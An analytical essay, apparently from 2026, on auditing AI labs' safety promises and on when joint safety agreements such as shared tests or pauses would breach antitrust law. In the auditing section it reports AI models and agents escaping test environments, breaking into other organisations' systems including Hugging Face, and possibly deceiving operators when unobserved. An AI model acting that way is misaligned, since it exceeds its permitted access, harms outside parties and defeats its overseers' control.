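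Some auditors have also complained about this. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two labs could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. An auditor might have helped design the controls it is judging, or a lab might leave a major risk out of the auditor's instructions. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, explain their methods, and have independent reviewers check their work.

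Patrick Sullivan, a vice president at the compliance auditor A-LIGN, wrote a similar commentary. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) summarises his argument that a credible market protects the public and keeps auditors who do the work properly "from being undercut by those who don't".

Both writers would profit from stricter rules. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits, as the article discloses. A-LIGN's *Meet Our Team* describes the company as a leading provider of cybersecurity compliance programmes. A rule that only accredited firms may audit a frontier lab would bring both firms business and might exclude a small research group that understands the models better. Desai accepts that technical evaluators and traditional auditors each have skills the other lacks. Whatever her motives, readers can easily confirm her criticism by reading the accord.

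She points to one service that tries to combine the two kinds of skill. The American accountants' institute and an organisation called AIUC now offer SOC 2, a standard examination of a company's controls, together with technical tests of the company's AI agents. Auditors repeat the tests every quarter, which suits agents that change several times a year better than the three-year certificates used in the chemical industry would.

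Companies also choose and pay their own auditors in financial reporting, but under much closer supervision. *Auditor Independence* (2024) explains that the SEC and a specialised body created by Congress in 2002 oversee the profession's independence rules and issue their own. Congress passed the law creating that body after the energy company Enron collapsed. In 2000 Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other services. The law bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and requires the partner in charge to change every five years. SAFA could copy both rules without waiting for a law.

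The independence of Anthropic's embedded evaluators also depends on the terms they work under. Evelyn Aswad, a law professor, raised questions about Anthropic's independent evaluations in *Just Security* in October 2026. Outsiders would want to know who appoints the evaluators, whether Anthropic can dismiss them, and what they may publish without its permission, since evaluators who work alongside the engineers may learn a great deal that they can't disclose.

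The Gujarat system would be fairly easy to adapt. The labs could pay into a common fund, an independent office could assign the auditors, and a second team could repeat a fifth of the tests. Repeating a test is easier for AI than for pollution because a lab can save an exact copy of a model, while smoke disperses. The lab would have to prove that the copy matched the model first tested, for example with the kind of logged fingerprint described earlier. CAISI could serve as the second team if it had enough staff.

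### What an auditor can check now

Some safety practices are easy to test, such as blocking internet access from test environments. Mascellino notes that in the incidents Anthropic reported, its models had reached the internet from test environments before they got into other organisations' systems. An auditor can try to reach the internet from inside a test environment. If the connection works when the lab says it should be blocked, the lab has failed the test.

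Auditors can also check company records. Company emails seen by *The New York Times* showed that OpenAI executives had asked for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks, according to Duball. An auditor with those emails and the dated results could have found this before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

| Practice | What an auditor can check now | What remains uncertain |
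|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents | Whether reports match the lab's system logs and the victim's, and whether they arrived on time | Incidents that nobody noticed |
| Protecting model weights | Who has access, and whether hired hackers can get in | Whether the defences would stop a determined government |
| Testing before release | Which tests the lab ran, when, on which version, and whether a second team gets the same result | Whether the tests would reveal every serious danger |
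| Keeping to a limit on loss | A model's loss on text that an independent body holds | Ability gained after pretraining, and models the lab did not disclose |
| Preventing deception | How a model behaves in the situations testers have tried | How it will behave in new ones, or when it believes nobody is watching |
| Keeping risk acceptable | Whether the lab set a threshold and followed it | Whether the threshold is low enough |

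The first three practices are the ones the companies could make definite promises about today. In the 2025 scores, the companies did worst on protecting model weights, although a security auditor can test this fairly well. They could have shown much more, for instance by letting an auditor publish a short opinion without details of their defences.

The last two rows are different because better auditors would not settle them. Researchers do not yet know how to prove that a model will not deceive its operators, and the acceptable level of risk is a choice about other people's safety. An auditor should therefore report which tests it ran and which risks it left out, as Desai recommends. If it simply called a model safe, customers and governments might relax their own checks because of a claim the auditor could not verify.

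## When does agreeing on safety become illegal collusion?

Competing labs can't adopt common tests, share auditors or set joint limits without making agreements with one another. The Sherman Act of 1890, an American antitrust law, forbids every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints, and they have two main ways of deciding which restraints are unreasonable.

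Some agreements are illegal in themselves, or *per se*. If competitors agree to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, a court will normally condemn the agreement without asking whether the prices were fair or the motives were good. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which works roughly like this:

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement harmed competition, for example by raising prices or slowing innovation in a market the companies dominate.
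2. The companies show that it also helped competition, perhaps by making possible a product that none of them could offer alone.
3. The plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.
4. If that reply fails, the court weighs the harm against the benefit.

If three labs agreed to run the same hacking test on their models, a customer who sued them would have to prove that the test harmed competition, which would be difficult. If the labs instead agreed not to release new models before June, proof of the agreement might be enough.

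### How courts came to accept private safety standards

Radiant Burners made a gas burner for heating buildings. The American Gas Association, whose members included utilities and appliance makers, tested such products and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. Radiant Burners said its burner had failed twice even though it was safer and more efficient than approved models, and that its competitors had influenced the tests. Utilities in the association then refused to supply gas for the burner.

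The lower courts dismissed the suit because the loss of one small manufacturer did not seem to hurt the public. The Supreme Court revived it in 1961 in an unsigned opinion, which treated the joint refusal to supply gas as a kind of restraint that is illegal however small the victim. The Court did not decide whether the burner was safe. Hovenkamp says the Court of the 1960s viewed private safety standards with "extreme suspicion" and came close to treating them as automatically illegal.

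By 1980 courts were more tolerant. In *Eliason*, a maker of commercial refrigerators sued the National Sanitation Foundation for rejecting its design, and lost. The appeals court said that a rejected company had to show either that the standards body had discriminated against it in favour of its competitors, or that the body's conduct as a whole was "manifestly anticompetitive and unreasonable". Courts now apply the rule of reason to genuine standard setting, though *Allied Tube* and *Hydrolevel* show that they will still punish members who abuse the process.

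A joint refusal to deal remains risky. A cloud provider could safely decide on its own to serve only labs that SAFA listed as in good standing. If the cloud providers agreed with one another to refuse all other labs, they would look much more like the gas utilities.

### Why safety is a limited defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that bidding on price would tempt engineers to cut corners, and that badly designed buildings could kill people. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that the rule of reason does not allow companies to argue that "competition itself is unreasonable". An industry that believes it needs less competition has to ask Congress for an exemption.

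The refrigerator standards in *Eliason* also exist for safety, but they produce their benefit differently from the engineers' rule. A restaurant owner who can't judge whether a refrigerator is hygienic can rely on the seal, and manufacturers then compete to sell refrigerators that carry it. The engineers' rule was supposed to make buildings safer by stopping engineers from competing on price.

Labs could defend a common test in the first way, because it would help a hospital compare their models. Their case for a joint slowdown would be much closer to the engineers' argument, because they would be saying that competition makes them careless. They may be right, and the risk may be far greater than that of a badly designed building, but a court following *Professional Engineers* would have trouble counting that in their favour.

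### The carmakers who agreed to do less

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. The department alleged that since 1953 the companies had agreed not to compete over equipment to reduce smog. Its complaint described several steps:

- In 1955 the companies agreed to share their pollution-control patents with one another free of charge.
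- In 1961 they agreed to wait until the 1963 models before fitting a device nationwide that kept engine fumes from escaping, although they could have fitted it to the 1962 models.
- In early 1964 they agreed to tell California that they could not install exhaust controls before the 1967 models.

That June, California approved four exhaust devices from outside suppliers, which made controls compulsory on 1966 models. The carmakers then found that they could meet the earlier date with their own equipment.

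The companies denied breaking the law and settled before trial, so no court determined what they had agreed to do. A judge approved the consent decree in October 1969. It barred the companies from conspiring to delay pollution controls and restricted their exchange of confidential technical information. Hovenkamp cites the judge's ruling when he writes that courts have generally not supported naked agreements to restrain innovation.

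Under the patent agreement, a carmaker had to give its rivals every improvement, so it could not gain an advantage by inventing one. This is the most awkward part of the case for AI labs, because sharing safety inventions sounds like what they should do. The W3C's free licence is narrower, covering only patents essential to a finished specification. A similar rule for SAFA's mandatory tests would leave labs free to compete over better safeguards.

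A later European case shows more clearly when cooperation becomes illegal. Diesel cars can remove most of their nitrogen oxides by injecting AdBlue, a solution of urea, into the exhaust. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held regular technical meetings about these systems. In July 2021 the European Commission found that from 2009 to 2014 the companies had illegally agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. The table shows which parts of their cooperation the Commission objected to.

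| What the carmakers worked on together | The Commission's view |
|---|---|
| A standard filler neck for AdBlue tanks | No concern |
| Quality standards for AdBlue | No concern |
| A software platform for controlling the dose | No concern |
| The size of the tanks and how far a car could go between refills | Part of the illegal agreement |
| A common estimate of how much AdBlue a car would use | Part of the illegal agreement |

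A tank's size matters because drivers dislike refilling it. Suppose thorough exhaust cleaning takes 2.5 litres of AdBlue per 1,000 kilometres. A car with a 16-litre tank would need a refill every 6,400 kilometres, while one with a 40-litre tank could go 16,000. A carmaker that wanted cleaner cars would have to give up some boot space for the larger tank. Once the companies agreed on tank sizes, each knew that competition from the others would not force it to give up that space.

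Volkswagen paid about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the arrangement. All three admitted taking part. This was the Commission's first cartel decision based entirely on an agreement to limit technical development, with no price fixing or market sharing. The Commission reduced the fines partly for that reason. The case was separate from Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

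The lawful projects in the table left each company free to clean its exhaust more thoroughly, while in the illegal ones the companies assured each other that none would. The same distinction can help sort AI safety rules. If SAFA required at least 100 hours of testing before release, a lab could do 300 and advertise it. If the labs agreed that 100 hours was enough and that nobody would do more, they would be repeating what the carmakers did. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors take a similar approach to environmental standards. To qualify for favourable treatment, an agreement must, among other conditions, leave members free to adopt stricter standards, and nobody may force an outsider to join.

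An agreement to limit capabilities is harder to classify. Unlike the carmakers, who held back safety equipment, labs that agreed to a slowdown would hold back the product and use the time to improve its safeguards. The public might benefit, but customers could still object under American law that competitors had agreed to sell them a worse product.

### What American law already protects

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, passed in 1984 and widened in 1993, makes joint technical work less legally risky. It guarantees that courts will judge joint research under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government of their project also face only actual damages if they lose an antitrust suit, instead of the usual triple damages. Felstead thinks that joint work on red-teaming methods (ways of attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or technical benchmarks would probably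 qualify.

The Act has two important gaps for AI labs. Its guarantee applies to companies that make or carry out a contract, so it may not cover researchers who phone a colleague at another lab about a flaw they have just found. It also excludes, with narrow exceptions, agreements that restrict how a member markets, distributes or provides its products. Felstead concludes that a joint pause would probably fall outside the Act.

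In 2004 the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act gave similar protection to standards bodies. A body found liable as ASME was in *Hydrolevel* could now owe a third as much, if it had notified the government of its work. To qualify, a body must be open, balance the interests of its participants, follow fair procedures, decide by consensus and offer an appeal. SAFA would not qualify if three labs wrote its rules in private. Even if SAFA qualified, the Act protects the organisation but not the companies taking part, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could still face triple damages for what they agreed there.

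Labs can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. The department's answer, called a business review letter, states only its current intentions. VITA got one before it adopted its rule on disclosing royalties. In 2015 the department sent IEEE a favourable letter about its patent policy. In 2020, under a different administration, it sent a second letter that warned against treating the first as an endorsement. A letter also doesn't stop customers or states from suing.

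These reviews often take months, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026). But in March 2020 the Justice Department and the FTC promised to answer requests about joint work on Covid-19 within seven days. The agencies could make the same promise for joint work on AI safety without waiting for Congress.

Until December 2024, companies could also consult the two agencies' guidelines on collaboration between competitors. These described "safety zones" of collaborations that the agencies would normally leave alone, such as those whose members together had no more than 20 per cent of the market, or research projects that faced at least three independent rivals. The leading labs would probably have been too large to benefit from either. But the guidelines also explained the agencies' reasoning, and the agencies withdrew them without a replacement.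 Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, voted against the withdrawal. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that he may therefore be willing to issue new guidelines.

### Has the law really stopped the labs from cooperating?

The clearest evidence that antitrust concerns have discouraged cooperation between AI labs comes from an effort to stop distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a competitor's. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all reported that Chinese labs distilled their models on a large scale. To recognise the accounts involved, the companies would need to compare what each had seen. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation. He said they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust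 concerns.

All the American labs would benefit from stopping distillation, so a lack of interest probably doesn't explain their silence. In other cases, labs could be using the law as an excuse. OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025, and Felstead suggests they may have avoided unreleased ones for fear of regulators. They might equally have wanted to keep their next products secret.

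Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer at V&E, argues that the labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Altman seemed to agree in September. When Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations, Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

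### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's essay, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they trace the alleged agreement largely to 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly backed Amodei's call to slow down. The subscribers say that slower progress would make their subscriptions worth less.

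A plaintiff must first prove that there was an agreement. A lab may slow down on its own for any reason, including an expectation that others will follow. OpenAI's decision to pause training in September would be lawful if it decided alone. In *Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff needs facts suggesting a real agreement, and that companies behaving alike is not enough. Four leaders endorsing the same plan on one day is more than similar behavior, but none of the reported statements set a rate of progress, a date or a list of models. A court might well decide that the leaders agreed on what would be desirable without promising one another anything.

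The subscribers would also have to show that they lost something, which means estimating how good the chatbots would otherwise have been. If they succeeded, the sums could be very large. For example, if 50 million people paid $20 a month and a slowdown made a year's subscription worth 5 per cent less, their combined loss would be $600 million.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Loss per subscriber | $12 |
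| Loss for 50 million subscribers | $600 million |
| After tripling | $1.8 billion |

Any one of the four companies could have to pay the whole amount, because antitrust defendants are jointly liable and federal law gives them no right to recover a share from the others. So a lab's lawyers may advise against joining an agreement even if they think it would probably survive in court.

The suit complains that slower AI harms customers, yet the subscribers' lead lawyer also warns that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies control its safety. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the subscribers do not object to the labs asking the government for regulation. This reflects the law, which lets competitors lobby together even for a rule that would reduce competition. The labs could therefore jointly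 ask Congress to limit how fast they develop AI, but they would take a serious risk by agreeing on a limit among themselves while they waited. By early December, no ruling in the case had been reported.

The White House accord might not protect the labs from a suit like this one, even though the government arranged it. In 1940, oil companies accused of fixing prices argued that federal officials had known about their programme. The Supreme Court ruled that officials who "winked at" such a scheme could not make it legal. Only Congress can grant an exemption or authorise officials to grant one.

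### The Banks–Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced such an exemption on 23 July, seven weeks before Amodei's essay. Earlier in the year, senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, before further negotiations, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers six kinds of risk. They include theft or distillation by hostile countries, help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of control over an AI system, and AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers. The sixth is unauthorised access to a model. Two or more companies could do either of the following:

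- exchange information or assistance about one of these risks
- agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI to reduce one of them, after giving the Justice Department written notice

The companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only for safety, with no more than an "insubstantial part" of the agreement serving another purpose. The Justice Department could ask a court to stop an agreement that failed this test. The court could also stop one that passed if the department showed that the agreement would probably increase the risks overall. A joint pause that let less careful foreign labs take the lead might be an example.

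The bill would allow much more than conversations about safety, because its second exemption would cover almost everything in Amodei's plan for American labs, including a joint slowdown. The labs would have to notify the Justice Department but would not need its approval, and the bill sets no limit on how long a pause could last. The notices would be exempt from public disclosure, so a customer or smaller competitor might never learn of a pause.

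*The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) lists price-fixing, dividing markets and boycotts among the things that would stay illegal, but the clause in the bill itself that keeps them illegal refers only to the exemption for sharing information. A court would probably still reject a pause designed to divide a market, because safety would not be its only purpose. Congress could remove the doubt by extending the clause to both exemptions.

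The bill's supporters include Google. An article in Just Security argues that the bill's safeguards make abuse "highly unlikely". The article discloses that its writers work with the Law Reform Institute, which advised the senators and supports the bill. It also gives an example of a delay that might need protection. The government asks labs for voluntary access to new models for up to 30 days before release. A lab that offered 90 days by itself could lose two months to its competitors, so several labs might offer 90 days only if they could do it together.

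Felstead has proposed a narrower exemption for pauses. He would amend the cooperative research act to allow limits on output in response to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability, if the process is "transparent, time-limited, and reviewable". That would avoid the Banks–Schiff bill's two main weaknesses, its secrecy and its lack of an end date. For sharing information, he prefers an exemption like the one Congress passed for cybersecurity in 2015, which was also the model for the bill. The agencies had already said in 2014 that antitrust law should not block companies from sharing information about cyberattacks, but companies wanted the certainty of a statute.

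Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) in November did not want an exemption from Congress. The most common view was that the rule of reason can handle genuine safety work, and that quick business review letters or other guidance would help. One respondent warned of "a long history" of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another thought *Professional Engineers* might prevent even the agencies from weighing safety against lost competition. This respondent also worried that if the agencies did so once, companies would ask them to weigh other social goals too.

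That last objection exposes a weakness in the majority's position, because guidance can reassure labs about agreements that are already lawful, such as common tests, but it can't make an unlawful one legal. If a joint pause is unlawful, the agencies can only promise not to sue over it, and the subscribers still could. Allowing the labs to agree on a pause would therefore require Congress to exempt it or order it. The Banks–Schiff bill had not become law when the Chamber published the answers, and it will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress meets in January.

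### Which of the labs' plans are riskiest

Felstead applies these rules to a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which labs pause work when a model shows dangerous capabilities. The legal risk depends heavily on who decides whether labs pause.

| Version of the scheme | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself whether to pause | Little, because there is no agreement |
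| Labs sign a contract to pause together | Considerable, and courts may treat it as illegal in itself |
| Each lab promises an independent auditor to pause when any lab's model fails | High, though objective tests would help the labs argue for the rule of reason |
| A law requires the pause | None |

The third version, the auditor scheme, is close to what a standards body might do. Every safety standard delays some products, since a heater that fails its test cannot be sold with the seal. The auditor scheme is unusual because one lab's failure would also stop its competitors, including those whose models had passed. Requiring only the lab that failed to wait would be a small change, and it would make the scheme legally safer because the arrangement would look much more like an ordinary standard.

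The same reasoning gives a rough order for the labs' other plans.

| Plan | Legal risk | What would increase it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared tests | Low | Choosing a test so that a competitor fails, or barring members from doing more |
| Incident reports | Low | Including prices, launch dates or customers' details |
| Accrediting auditors | Low to moderate | Excluding qualified auditors, or agreeing to shun labs that use them |
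| Limits on capability | High | Limiting models that have adequate safeguards |
| Joint pauses | Highest | Having no end date, or leaving out the labs that would lose most |

Incident reports are easy to keep in the low-risk group. A lab can tell others how an agent escaped from a test environment without saying when it plans to sell the agent. An independent officer, as suggested earlier, could also remove commercial details from a report before passing it on.

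OpenAI's proposed limits on perplexity are a hard case because perplexity measures how capable a model is, not how dangerous. Two labs might reach the same limit and both have to stop, even if one had excellent safeguards and the other had hardly any. The limit would resemble a safety test with an unusual trigger if each lab could continue once its own monitoring was good enough, but it would be a joint pause if all of them had to wait until the last one was ready.

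So the labs can start on most of SAFA's reported duties without an exemption. They would reduce the risk further by asking for a business review letter and letting competitors such as Cohere join the drafting. Amodei's speed limits raise a bigger antitrust problem, but the law he proposed in November would remove it, because a lab that slows down to obey a statute has not made an agreement with its rivals.
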